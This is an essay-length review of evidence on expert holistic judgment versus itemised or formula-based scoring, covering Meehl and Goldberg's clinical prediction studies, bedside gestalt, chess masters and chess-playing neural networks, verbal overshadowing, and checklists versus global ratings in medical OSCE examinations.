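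*Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) quotes an address in which Meehl predicted that skilled clinicians would beat a statistical formula, and that the formula would beat trainees. He thought trainees more or less add up the scales, but with poor weights and little consistency. "The skilled cliniker employs a configural function," Meehl said, and he expected the gain from this to outweigh the clinician's own errors of weighting and consistency.

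Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate 861 patient profiles from seven hospitals and clinics. Every patient had been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, and the psychologists rated how likely psychosis was. The best formula Goldberg found for predicting the diagnosis adds three of the profile's scales and subtracts two others, all with equal weight. In these patients, it correlated 0.44 with the diagnosis. The most accurate clinician's ratings correlated 0.39, and the average for the 29 was 0.28. Goldberg tried a large number of configural rules in 1965 and more in 1969, and none did as well as the five-scale sum.

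This left open whether experts judge configurally. In 1968 Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer tested radiologists, who judged from signs on an X-ray whether a stomach ulcer was malignant. According to Slovic's summary in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), the radiologists used some signs configurally, but a weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

Slovic then gave two stockbrokers 128 invented companies to rate, each described by 11 factors such as dividend yield and profit margin. Interactions between factors accounted for only 7% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 5% in the other's. Slovic argues that such percentages make configural judgment look rarer than it is. Variance depends on the square of an effect, so an interaction half as strong as a single factor accounts for a quarter as much variance. Interactions made up 27% and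 19% of the total effect when each effect was measured by how far it moved the average rating.

In some of these interactions, the effect of one cue reversed direction depending on another, which no weighted sum can capture. One broker liked a high dividend when profit margins were falling but preferred a low one when they were rising. The broker explained that a company with good growth ahead doesn't usually pay out much, so a large dividend alongside rising margins suggests that the prospects are less good than they look. This reasoning is sensible, but an atomic-claim grader that scored "the dividend is high" by itself could not give credit for it. Slovic couldn't test whether the reasoning makes money, because the companies were fictional and had no share prices to check the ratings against.

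In 1970 Goldberg reanalyzed the MMPI ratings with the lens model, which can separate valid from invalid configural judgment. The typical clinician's $C$ was small, at 0.08, but accuracy on this task was low in general. Even the best-fitting sum of all eleven scales correlated only 0.46 with the diagnosis. By the lens model equation, $C$ contributed about 0.05 of the typical clinician's accuracy of 0.28, or roughly a sixth.

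In Goldberg's study, 25 of the 29 clinicians were less accurate than the formulas fitted to their own ratings. Formulas fitted to a tenth of the profiles and tested on the rest still won 72% of the comparisons. But when Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, much of the random error cancelled out and $C$ rose to 0.13. The pooled ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.33 for the formula fitted to them. So the clinicians seem to have shared some valid way of reading the profiles that a weighted sum could not express.

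Many psychologists drew a harsher conclusion. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, wrote that the part of judgment that a weighted sum doesn't capture is "unrelated to accuracy". Meehl had once backed the skilled clinician. Their claim is fair enough as a practical summary, but it overstates Goldberg's result. He found a weak relation that was positive in all but the smallest of the seven samples.

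Ganzach's 1997 paper tests the other half of Meehl's prediction by dividing the 29 clinicians into 13 staff psychologists and 16 trainees. The staff psychologists judged more configurally, giving extra weight to whichever scores looked most pathological more strongly than the trainees did. But their ratings correlated 0.285 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.281 for the trainees, so people can evidently learn to judge a case more configurally without judging it more accurately. Ganzach attributes the extra weighting to training that teaches psychologists to look for illness.

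A year later Ganzach identified the valid part as the two scatter rules, which slightly improved on the five-scale sum. Across the 29 clinicians, reliance on the scatter of the psychotic scales correlated 0.57 with $C$. The rules also held for 300 patients whom hospital staff had diagnosed without the MMPI results, which suggests that the rules didn't work only because the staff read the MMPI in the same way as the clinicians.

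Meehl was therefore right that the profiles held configural information and that clinicians could use some of it, but he overestimated how much it improved prediction. The scatter rules add 0.02 to 0.04 to the correlation, whereas the typical clinician's correlation was 0.16 below that of the plain sum. Clinicians with better configural insight would still have been less accurate than the sum unless they also corrected their weights and became more consistent.

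### Gestalt at the bedside

A doctor examining a patient has far more information than the eleven numbers in a profile, so the doctor's overall judgment, or gestalt, is harder to beat than a reading of the profile. It is also harder to interpret, because a doctor who does better than a score may have combined the cues better or may have seen cues that the score leaves out.

Dawes and colleagues point out that if a doctor and a formula have the same information, any difference in their accuracy must come from how they use it. If the doctor has more information and is still less accurate, the formula is clearly the better way of combining it. But if the doctor has more information and is more accurate, the result is ambiguous until someone adds the extra cues to the formula. In their example, a critical care specialist who examined patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a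 score for the severity of illness. The specialist may have noticed things that the score ignored. A later version, APACHE-III, was more accurate than doctors at predicting which intensive care patients would survive.

A study by Hillel Einhorn separates experts' ability to judge individual cues from their ability to combine them unusually well. Pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and on overall severity. The overall rating had hardly any relation to how long the patient lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had picked up useful information in the individual features that their overall ratings failed to capture. This is about as good an argument for atomic grading as the human evidence offers.

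Doctors do better in more recent medical studies. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 46 comparisons between clinical judgment and prediction rules, most of which were statistical formulas that turn a few findings into a score. For each, they measured what share of the patients cleared of a disease by the doctor or by the rule actually had it. The shares were similar in 36 comparisons (78%). On this measure, the rule did worse than the doctor in eight comparisons and better in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms.

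Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to caution. In one study of 8,138 patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, doctors cleared 67%, and 3.0% of those had a clot. A rule called PERC cleared 24%, and 1.3% of those had a clot. The rule was safer because it cleared fewer patients, and the doctors might have matched it by being equally strict.

The review uses "similar" loosely. In a study of 80 children with ankle injuries, the doctors missed 6 of 17 fractures and the Ottawa ankle rules missed none. The review counts this as similar, presumably because the rules cleared only 19 children, too few to establish a difference. Most of the 31 studies also had serious weaknesses or reported too little detail to rule them out.

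In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors recorded their findings on a structured form, so they would usually have had the rule's cues plus whatever else they could see and hear. A tie is therefore better evidence for the rule's way of combining information than for the doctors', because the rule performed equally well with less information. But the form may also have helped the doctors by making them check everything.

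#### Heart attacks

Gestalt has been poor at identifying acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Dezman, Mattu and Body (2017), in *Utility of the History and Physical Examination*, review three studies of patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. In a study led by Jeffrey Kline, with 840 patients, gestalt had an AUROC of 0.64, and experienced physicians did no better than residents or physician assistants.

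That study was a hard test because it excluded patients whose heart tracing (ECG) already showed a problem or whom the treating physician wanted to admit. Only 23 of the remaining patients had the syndrome. In a study led by Richard Body, gestalt scored 0.76 among 458 patients with suspected cardiac chest pain. In the third study, the physicians' ratings scored only 0.54 to 0.55, but the physicians rated how typical the chest pain was, which is a single cue and hard to call gestalt.

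The cues were too weak for any method of combining them to work well, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the physicians combined them badly. Dezman and colleagues report that many individual symptoms and risk factors were barely better than chance, and that the traditional cardiac risk factors together scored 0.59.

Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, report a much better result from 1,151 patients at a Swedish emergency department. Physicians rated their suspicion of acute coronary syndrome on four levels. Of the 21 patients they called obvious cases, 17 had the syndrome, compared with none of the 441 under no suspicion. The paper concludes that the physicians' overall judgment, or gestalt, was better than any of its components: the history of the pain, the ECG and a blood test for troponin, a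 protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

But the physicians had all three components when they gave their verdict, and a simple sum of the three would probably also have beaten each component alone, though Mokhtari and colleagues didn't test one. Gestalt was hardly better than the pain history alone at ruling the syndrome out, since only one of the 415 patients with an unsuspicious history had it. The form also suggested what each level should mean. An obvious case, for example, had typical symptoms and certain new ECG changes. The physicians could ignore these definitions, but any who followed them were applying a written configural rule that an atomic grader could also have had on its list.

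#### Infections

In a recent Basel study, physicians' gestalt predicted bacterial infection better than the blood tests hospitals use for this purpose. *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (Espejo, Nieves-Ortega et al., 2025) covered 444 patients who arrived with signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. After a brief first contact, and before any blood results or scans, the physician in charge marked the probability of a bacterial infection on a line from 0 to 10. These marks had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for C-reactive protein, 0.73 for the white cell count and 0.67 for procalcitonin.

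Here the physicians had more information. Each blood test is one cue, while the physician had met the patient and knew the vital signs and the history that the triage nurse had taken. Knowing just the site of the infection would have helped a good deal, since all 76 confirmed urinary infections were bacterial, but only 114 of the 205 respiratory ones were. A formula that added the site and the main symptoms to C-reactive protein might have closed much of the gap. Espejo and colleagues didn't try one, and they didn't record what each physician knew, so nobody can now reconstruct it.

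The same physicians also judged whether each patient had more than a 50% chance of dying within 30 days. Here the comparison was the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The physicians scored 0.84 and the sum scored 0.83, both adjusted for age and sex. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 29 deaths, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out much of what a physician might have thought. Still, the physicians had a large lead over single blood tests but almost none over a sum of several cues, even though they had seen more information than the sum included.

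Earlier studies of sepsis, the dangerous reaction to infection that these physicians were trying to catch early, are also inconclusive. Espejo and colleagues cite two in which clinicians' impressions tracked the severity of sepsis and helped to separate patients who needed intensive care from those who could go to an ordinary ward. But they add that the first suspicion of sepsis in this work came from tools such as qSOFA, a three-item checklist. The scores may therefore have influenced the clinicians' impressions.

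#### Using the impression as a cue

A hospital could show the doctor the formula's answer and let the doctor overrule it. Dawes and colleagues report that this arrangement did worse than the formula alone in the few settings where researchers had tried it, including the MMPI task. The review by Sanders and colleagues includes five medical comparisons of a rule alone with a doctor who had the rule's result. In three, both missed similar shares of disease, and in the other two the rule alone missed more. In one of those two, surgeons who had an appendicitis score missed none of 256 cases, while the score alone missed about a tenth.

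Dawes and colleagues prefer to put the impression into the formula as one more cue. The Wells score, the best-known rule for blood clots in the lung, already does this. It gives points for items such as a fast heart rate, and three points if the doctor thinks another diagnosis is less likely. The method also measures how much gestalt adds. If the impression still improves the prediction after the formula includes every cue the doctor used, the doctor was doing something other than adding up the cues. Neither the Swedish nor the Basel study ran that test, so the two best results for gestalt could both come from doctors who noticed cues the formula lacked and simply added them to the rest.

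## Chess judgment and reasoning that experts cannot fully put into words

The Swedish and Basel studies left open whether the doctors combined their cues well or had just seen more of them. Chess removes that doubt because the whole position is visible. Chess engines, programs that calculate much further ahead than people can, also make it possible to check a player's judgment by rating the move itself, whether or not the player explained it. A grader of written claims has only the explanation, and strong players can't always give a good one.

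### What a master sees in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found few differences in how chess masters and weaker players searched for moves. Masters considered about as many moves but thought of good ones sooner. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. After seeing a middle-game position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's lead disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

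The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items and a master recalls 20 pieces or more, each item must contain four or five pieces, linked by relations such as attack and defence. Chase and Simon thought players perceive these groups too quickly to describe the process accurately.

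Later work found that stronger players have a small advantage even on random positions. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had three players. Players recalled about one more piece for every 400 points of Elo, a rating based on game results, compared with about five more on real positions.

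*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reports the same pattern in fields such as music and programming. Skill correlated 0.41 with recall of scrambled material, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies. Scrambled material has no overall structure to perceive, so Sala and Gobet argue that experts must rely partly on a large store of small patterns. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) describes a larger repeat of the chess experiment, with 25 rated players and 25 people who didn't know the game. The size of a player's largest chunk rose with rating.

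A chess master thus seems to perceive the board in groups of pieces, rather than piece by piece or as a single whole. A grader that kept these groups together would lose less information than one that listed each piece, but it would need to know which pieces belong together. The experiments tested memory, so they are only indirect evidence about how masters judge who is winning.

### Strong moves without search

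Chess engines traditionally find moves by searching through possible continuations. Some neural networks now choose a move from the position without searching, so they produce no list of variations that anyone could read. The best-known example has 270 million parameters and learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading engine. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating as 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which introduced the network, reports that it reaches this level only against human opponents and is still weaker than Stockfish.

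Some of these networks handle positions in which one piece's role depends on another. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a white rook on b3. If White has a pawn on b2, the network pushes its own pawn to b4, trapping the rook. The network also recognised a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break, and found the only move that held the draw.

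A network that doesn't search may still look ahead internally, so its play may not be intuition. Earlier work on Leela, an open-source family of chess networks, found traces of upcoming tactical moves in its internal states. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried to detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside the 270-million-parameter network. Detection was up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65% accurate in the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift toward concepts alien to people, but the later layers may instead discard information no longer needed to choose a move.

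### Teaching by example

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn chess knowledge without a description of it. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and uses search. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

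The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it to choose the right moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped about a quarter of the remaining concepts because human games already expressed them well enough.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on 12 to 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

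No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles or from learning to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues think learning to look for odd moves is the less likely explanation, because players this strong do that anyway. They did run the comparison on the computer students, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random AlphaZero positions. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without any written claims that a grader could have scored.

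### One position, taken apart

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to move White's bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

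A few moves later AlphaZero lets Black take its queen. The features of the resulting position can be listed as separate claims and judged by the usual rules of thumb:

| Claim | Judged by itself |
|---|---|
| White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop | Bad for White, who gives nine points for six |
| Black has castled | Good for Black |
| White's bishop on d4 has an open diagonal toward Black's king | Good for White |
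| Black's pawn is on h6, not h7 | A slight weakness for Black |

White is better, even though the items on the list add up in Black's favour because none of them comes close to making up for the queen White sacrificed. According to Schut and colleagues, the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and without that pawn the same sacrifice would lose the game for White.

To get both verdicts right, a weighted sum would have to make one step of a pawn worth more than the gap between a lost position and a good one. It would then add that bonus in every other position with a black pawn on h6, including quiet ones where the pawn hardly matters. The pawn's value here comes from its relation to the exposed king and the missing queen.

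An atomic-claim grader could give full marks to an explanation of the grandmaster's move as good development, because its claims would be true. Moving the bishop to g5 and then back to e3 looks indecisive. "The queen sacrifice works because the pawn is on h6" is an atomic claim that an engine can check. But the researchers had AlphaZero's calculations when they wrote their explanation, and they still warn that it may not capture the whole concept. A strong player who only felt that the pawn should be provoked would have had no explanation to write down.

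### Better moves, worse explanations

Language models have the opposite difficulty, because they write about chess easily but often play it badly. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) combined the two abilities by connecting a small language model to one of the Leela chess networks. Their system, QUEEN, writes an analysis, recommends a move and predicts how play will continue. An early version chose an acceptable first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles with the chess network but only 9.7% without it, so most of the chess judgment came from the network, which doesn't produce text.

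Bhaskar and colleagues graded the system in three ways. They estimated its playing strength from 32 games against engines. They used Stockfish to check the predicted line of play, counting as a mistake any move that lowered the expected win rate by at least 10%. Finally, they had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, score the prose from 1 to 5 on "structural coherence" (whether the explanation considers the right alternatives) and "conceptual coherence" (whether it uses ideas such as forks and pins correctly and invents nothing).

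| | QUEEN | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength (Elo) | 2697 | 2071 | 2201 |
| First move not a mistake | 97.1% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| Whole predicted line free of mistakes | 66.6% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Structural coherence | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Conceptual coherence | 2.76 | 3.61 | 3.30 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.99 | 4.98 |

The percentages come from 1,000 positions in ordinary human games. QUEEN is by far the strongest of the three players but has the lowest score for conceptual coherence. Using that score to decide whose move to play would mean choosing the weakest player in the table.

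GPT-5.6-Sol judged its own explanations alongside those of the other models, so it may have favoured its own. But it also rated Gemini's concepts above QUEEN's, and Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN describes motifs that aren't on the board. QUEEN's low score is probably fair as a grade for its explanations. The score also has little to do with splitting text into atomic claims, since the judge scored each quality for the explanation as a whole.

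The predicted lines give a better idea of what a strict step-by-step grader would do. If it rejected every answer whose line contained a mistake, it would reject 33.4% of QUEEN's answers. Only 2.9% of QUEEN's first moves were mistakes, so about nine in ten of the rejected answers would recommend a sound move, compared with about two in three for GPT-5.6-Sol. These rejections would be correct if the grade was meant for the analysis. If it was meant for the move, they would be wrong most often for the best player.

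Explanations can also earn too much credit. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had older and smaller language models explain their moves in 200 endgame puzzles. In the pawn endings, 78% of GPT-4.1-mini's explanations mentioned an expected idea, such as promoting a pawn, but only 13% of its moves matched the solution. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned an expected idea accompanied the right move 9% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. A rubric with the item "names the relevant endgame idea" would have passed most of these answers.

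Parfenova also removed the moves from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations and asked the same model to work out which move each one supported. It recovered that move 38 to 40% of the time, and the correct move only 6 to 9% of the time. Other models recovered both far less often. The models were weak players, so their explanations couldn't be expected to indicate moves they hadn't found. Still, they defended bad moves in competent chess language, so such language is a poor guide to whether a move is good.

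### When describing something makes people worse at it

People or models must write out their reasons before a grader can score them, and writing them out can lower accuracy. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery, then had half of them describe the robber's face. According to *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, those who described the face were worse at picking the robber out of eight photographs.

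Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and it has held up better than many findings of its time. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* reports that 23 laboratories repeated the experiment and their combined results confirmed the effect. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, found it in children from about seven years old as well as in adults. They also found no association between how accurately people described a face and how accurately they identified it. Checking each statement in a witness's description would therefore have revealed little about whether the witness could recognise the robber.

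The evidence is weaker when the face is still in view. In *Let's talk about faces*, people who had described faces to a partner became slightly worse at matching photographs afterwards, but they may just have been tired.

People do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. These tasks have rules or similarities that are hard to state. Researchers have used this finding to identify tasks on which a chain of thought might also hurt language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three that showed the effect in both people and models: learning an artificial grammar, recognising faces, and learning a concept from examples.

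Results from 2026 are more mixed. Many current models have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested this mode on spelling puzzles, such as checking whether a string of letters is a palindrome. Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on some tasks and barely changed Gemma4-31B's. Palindromes follow an explicit rule, so the loss can't come from knowledge that is hard to express. *BrainBench* (2026) found that thinking helped with questions about what somebody really meant, but hurt on trick wording and simple physics, where the first answer was sometimes right.

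On questions about other people's beliefs, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Limiting the length also reduced the failures, which suggests that the pattern is not just a result of harder questions leading to longer reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checked what a model would answer at each point in its reasoning. Once a model had reached the right answer, it had only about a 20% chance of still holding it around 100 steps later. Some of those first right answers must have been lucky guesses, and the questions that led to another 100 steps of reasoning were probably harder.

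The losses from written reasoning depend on the model and the task, so they don't make it a bad idea in general. Some of them resemble ordinary overthinking more than the loss of an impression that words can't capture. A developer who requires written steps in order to grade them should compare accuracy with and without the requirement.

### Trusting a judgment without its reasons

A sceptic can accept all this and still refuse to credit an unexplained judgment, because an observer cannot tell a master's feeling about a position from a beginner's. Reasons let someone else check the particular case. Without them, the only basis for trust is how often the same judge has been right before.

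In chess that record is easy to get, because Stockfish can check a judge's moves in a thousand positions. An unexplained move from QUEEN has about a 97% chance of being acceptable in an ordinary position, compared with 39% for C1-4B, another small chess-playing language model that Bhaskar and colleagues tested. People came to trust engines in the same way, by seeing them win games.

Few other fields have anything like this. The Basel study had too few deaths to distinguish the physicians' accuracy from that of a simple sum, and comparing clinicians' readings of personality profiles with a formula took hundreds of recorded diagnoses. Someone who advises on mergers or treaties may see only a handful of outcomes in a career, each with many causes. In such fields, a grader that ignores unexplained judgment will sometimes discard good advice, but nobody can say how often. Crediting such judgment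 would also reward people who are merely confident.

A track record also applies only to the kind of case that produced it. QUEEN's first moves were acceptable in 97.1% of ordinary positions but in 91.6% of tactical puzzles, where the right move is often a sacrifice that looks wrong at first.

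## Checklists and overall ratings in medical examinations

Medical examiners often score the same performance twice, once with a checklist and once with an overall rating. These paired scores are the closest human evidence to a direct comparison of atomic and holistic grading. In the best-known study, practising physicians got higher overall ratings than students but lower checklist scores.

The usual setting is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed in the 1970s. Students move through a circuit of timed stations, often ten or more. At many stations they meet a standardized patient, a person trained to present the same illness in the same way to every student. An examiner or the standardized patient marks on a checklist which actions the student performed, such as asking when the pain started. The score is usually the percentage of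 listed actions performed. Many examiners also give an overall rating, for instance on a five-point scale from unsatisfactory to excellent.

### High ratings, low scores

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each interviewed two standardized patients with psychiatric problems for 15 minutes. An examiner marked the content of each interview on a yes-or-no checklist and gave an overall rating of how the interviewer conducted it. The family physicians had significantly higher overall ratings than the students and residents but significantly lower checklist scores.

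The two scores differed in what they measured as well as in format, since one covered content and the other process. A physician who listened well but skipped some questions would show this pattern even if both scores were accurate.

Everyone also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end. Accuracy improved in all three groups, with no significant differences among them. The diagnoses therefore don't confirm either the overall ratings, on which the physicians did better, or the checklist scores, on which they did worse. But the test is weak, because with only 28 final diagnoses per group, even a gap between 70% and 85% correct would not have been significant.

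The usual explanation is that experts ask fewer but better-chosen questions. In the 2008 essay *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley argues that experts reach a decision in fewer steps and so leave more boxes unticked. In *Taking Standardized Patient-Based Examinations to the Next Level* (2004), Petrusa cites research from the early 1970s in which specialists thought of the right diagnosis sooner than other competent doctors and needed less information to confirm it.

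Suppose a checklist has 20 items, six of which decide the diagnosis. A physician who covers those six and four others scores 50%. A student who covers five of the deciding items and 12 others scores 85%. If only the deciding items counted, the physician would get 100% and the student 83%. Giving the deciding items extra weight would also put the physician ahead, but each would have to count for more than eight of the other items.

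The explanation is plausible, but Hodges's group found only weak support for it in what people said. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) coded every utterance from groups of the same size in the same kind of interview. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the family physicians said. The differences between groups were "not robust", and only the use of summary statements differed significantly. The physicians' diagnoses in the first study don't support the explanation either, because someone who recognises an illness quickly should be ahead after two minutes.

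Training may explain part of the gap. Petrusa points out that medical schools teach students to take a complete history and judge them on whether they can reproduce all of it. The students were used to performing in the way a checklist measures, while the physicians had spent years fitting their questions to each patient.

### Later comparisons

Wood and Pugh, both at the University of Ottawa, later tested whether the result holds outside psychiatry. They used 27 stations from three rounds of a nine-station examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had overall ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations.

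The other 13 stations showed neither pattern, so Wood and Pugh's study is better evidence that Hodges's result is uncommon than that checklists reliably track training. It also included no one past the fourth year of residency, so it did not test practising physicians, who had the lowest checklist scores in Hodges's study.

The largest body of evidence is in Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*. They collected 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, that used both methods to assess the same skills in simulations. In the 16 studies that allowed the comparison, checklist scores and overall ratings correlated 0.76. The two methods usually distinguished levels of training about equally well, and where one did better it was typically the overall rating. The review also pooled several kinds of reliability, on a scale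 where 1 means perfect consistency:

| Consistency between | Overall ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Items on the same form | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed with each other about as well using checklists as using overall ratings, which counts against the old complaint that checklists only look objective. Overall ratings were more consistent from item to item, but that isn't necessarily a strength, because a halo effect would also produce consistent scores. The estimate of item-to-item consistency for checklists is also very imprecise, because it comes from only four studies.

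Many of these ratings are only loosely "overall." The rating forms had six items on average, compared with 19 for the checklists. An examiner who scores six broad qualities and adds them up is still splitting the performance into criteria, just broader ones. Much of the review therefore compares scoring on a few broad criteria with scoring on many narrow ones.

It also does not test Hodges's setting. Sherbino notes in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86* that it excluded studies with standardized patients. Nearly all the tasks were technical, such as surgery and endoscopy, and Ilgen and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to cognitive tasks. A surgical procedure often has a standard sequence of steps that everyone should complete, whereas a good interview depends on what the patient says.

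Khan, Khan and Cho, in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, found some sign of this difference among 93 Saudi students. In the second of two examinations, checklist scores accounted for 74% and 86% of the variance in overall ratings at two patient-management stations, but only 40% and 45% at two history-taking stations. The pattern wasn't consistent, since the figure was 85% at one history-taking station in the first examination.

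In *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026) analysed the final examination of 36 medical students in Rwanda. The examination covered a wide range of tasks, but the students were all at the same level of training. Each student went through 15 stations of 12 minutes each, where examiners completed a weighted checklist and then rated the student as failed, borderline or passed. The two scores correlated 0.92 over the whole examination. Examiners rated the student as failed in six of the 540 encounters, but Ibrahim and colleagues report that nobody fell below the checklist pass mark of 64.4% at any station. They conclude that overall ratings pick up weak performances that checklists miss.

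The evidence for that conclusion is thin. No independent measure shows that the six performances deserved to fail. The checklist result is also odd, because scores at one station averaged 73.3% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, which would normally put about a fifth of the students below the pass mark.

### What examiners rate

In Rwanda, and in 39 of the 45 studies in the review, the same person gave both scores, so one may have influenced the other. Regehr and colleagues avoided this in a 1996 examination of 53 surgical residents, who performed simulated operations at eight stations. One surgeon completed a checklist and then gave an overall rating, and a second surgeon gave only an overall rating. The checklist accounted for 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the first surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. The researchers found much the same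 pattern when they used the scores to predict independent assessments of the finished operations.

The second surgeon's ratings predicted training about as well, so the overall rating didn't depend on filling in a checklist first. Checklist scores also tracked training fairly well by themselves, and there was no sign that experience lowered them. But these were again technical tasks performed by residents.

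Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, assessed 39 medical students with detailed checklists and another 57 with a single overall rating at each of the same eight stations. The two methods were equally reliable and correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. The study shows that a single rating can replace a checklist without losing reliability, but it provides little evidence about expertise because all the students were at the same stage of training.

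A University of Ottawa thesis, *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, comes closer to the kind of interview that Hodges studied. It covers 1,587 candidates in a medical licensing examination, with one case of depression and one of delirium. In each case, one physician completed the checklist and another used a rating scale written for that case. The rating scales were more internally consistent, at 0.87 and 0.79 compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists. Their strongest correlation was with a separate rating of how the candidate got on with the patient, and according to the thesis they may not measure the intended part of clinical expertise.

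Hodges's result may have the same weakness. Family physicians talk to patients all day, and an examiner who rates the conduct of an interview will reward that experience. Practising physicians also tend to look and sound older than students, so the examiners could probably guess each candidate's level of training. High overall ratings may therefore reflect rapport or apparent seniority as well as clinical reasoning.

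Whether an examiner's checklist score or overall grade is stricter can depend on how borderline grades are counted. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs* (Pell, Homer and Fuller, 2015) describes a station where 26 of 230 students passed the checklist without getting a clear pass overall, while nine got a clear pass overall but failed the checklist. Pell and colleagues suggest that such imbalances often arise because assessors notice unsafe or unprofessional behaviour that isn't on the checklist. But all 26 students had a "borderline" overall grade, which the paper counts as not passing. If borderline counted as a pass, 31 students would have passed overall and failed the checklist, and none would have done the reverse.

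### Itemising or rewarding thoroughness

A checklist rewards thoroughness when it gives points for many routine actions and weights them equally with the few that matter most. In Petrusa's example of a patient with acute abdominal pain, testing for rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor lifts a pressing hand, which can be a sign of a surgical emergency) earns the same credit as asking whether anything makes the pain better.

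The way examiners choose items can make this worse. Chumley observes that experts vary greatly in what they ask a particular patient, so a panel that has to agree ends up with the items everyone accepts. Many of these, such as asking when the symptoms started, require no knowledge of the illness. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of 29 papers found that only 41% described how the checklist was developed and only three reported using published evidence.

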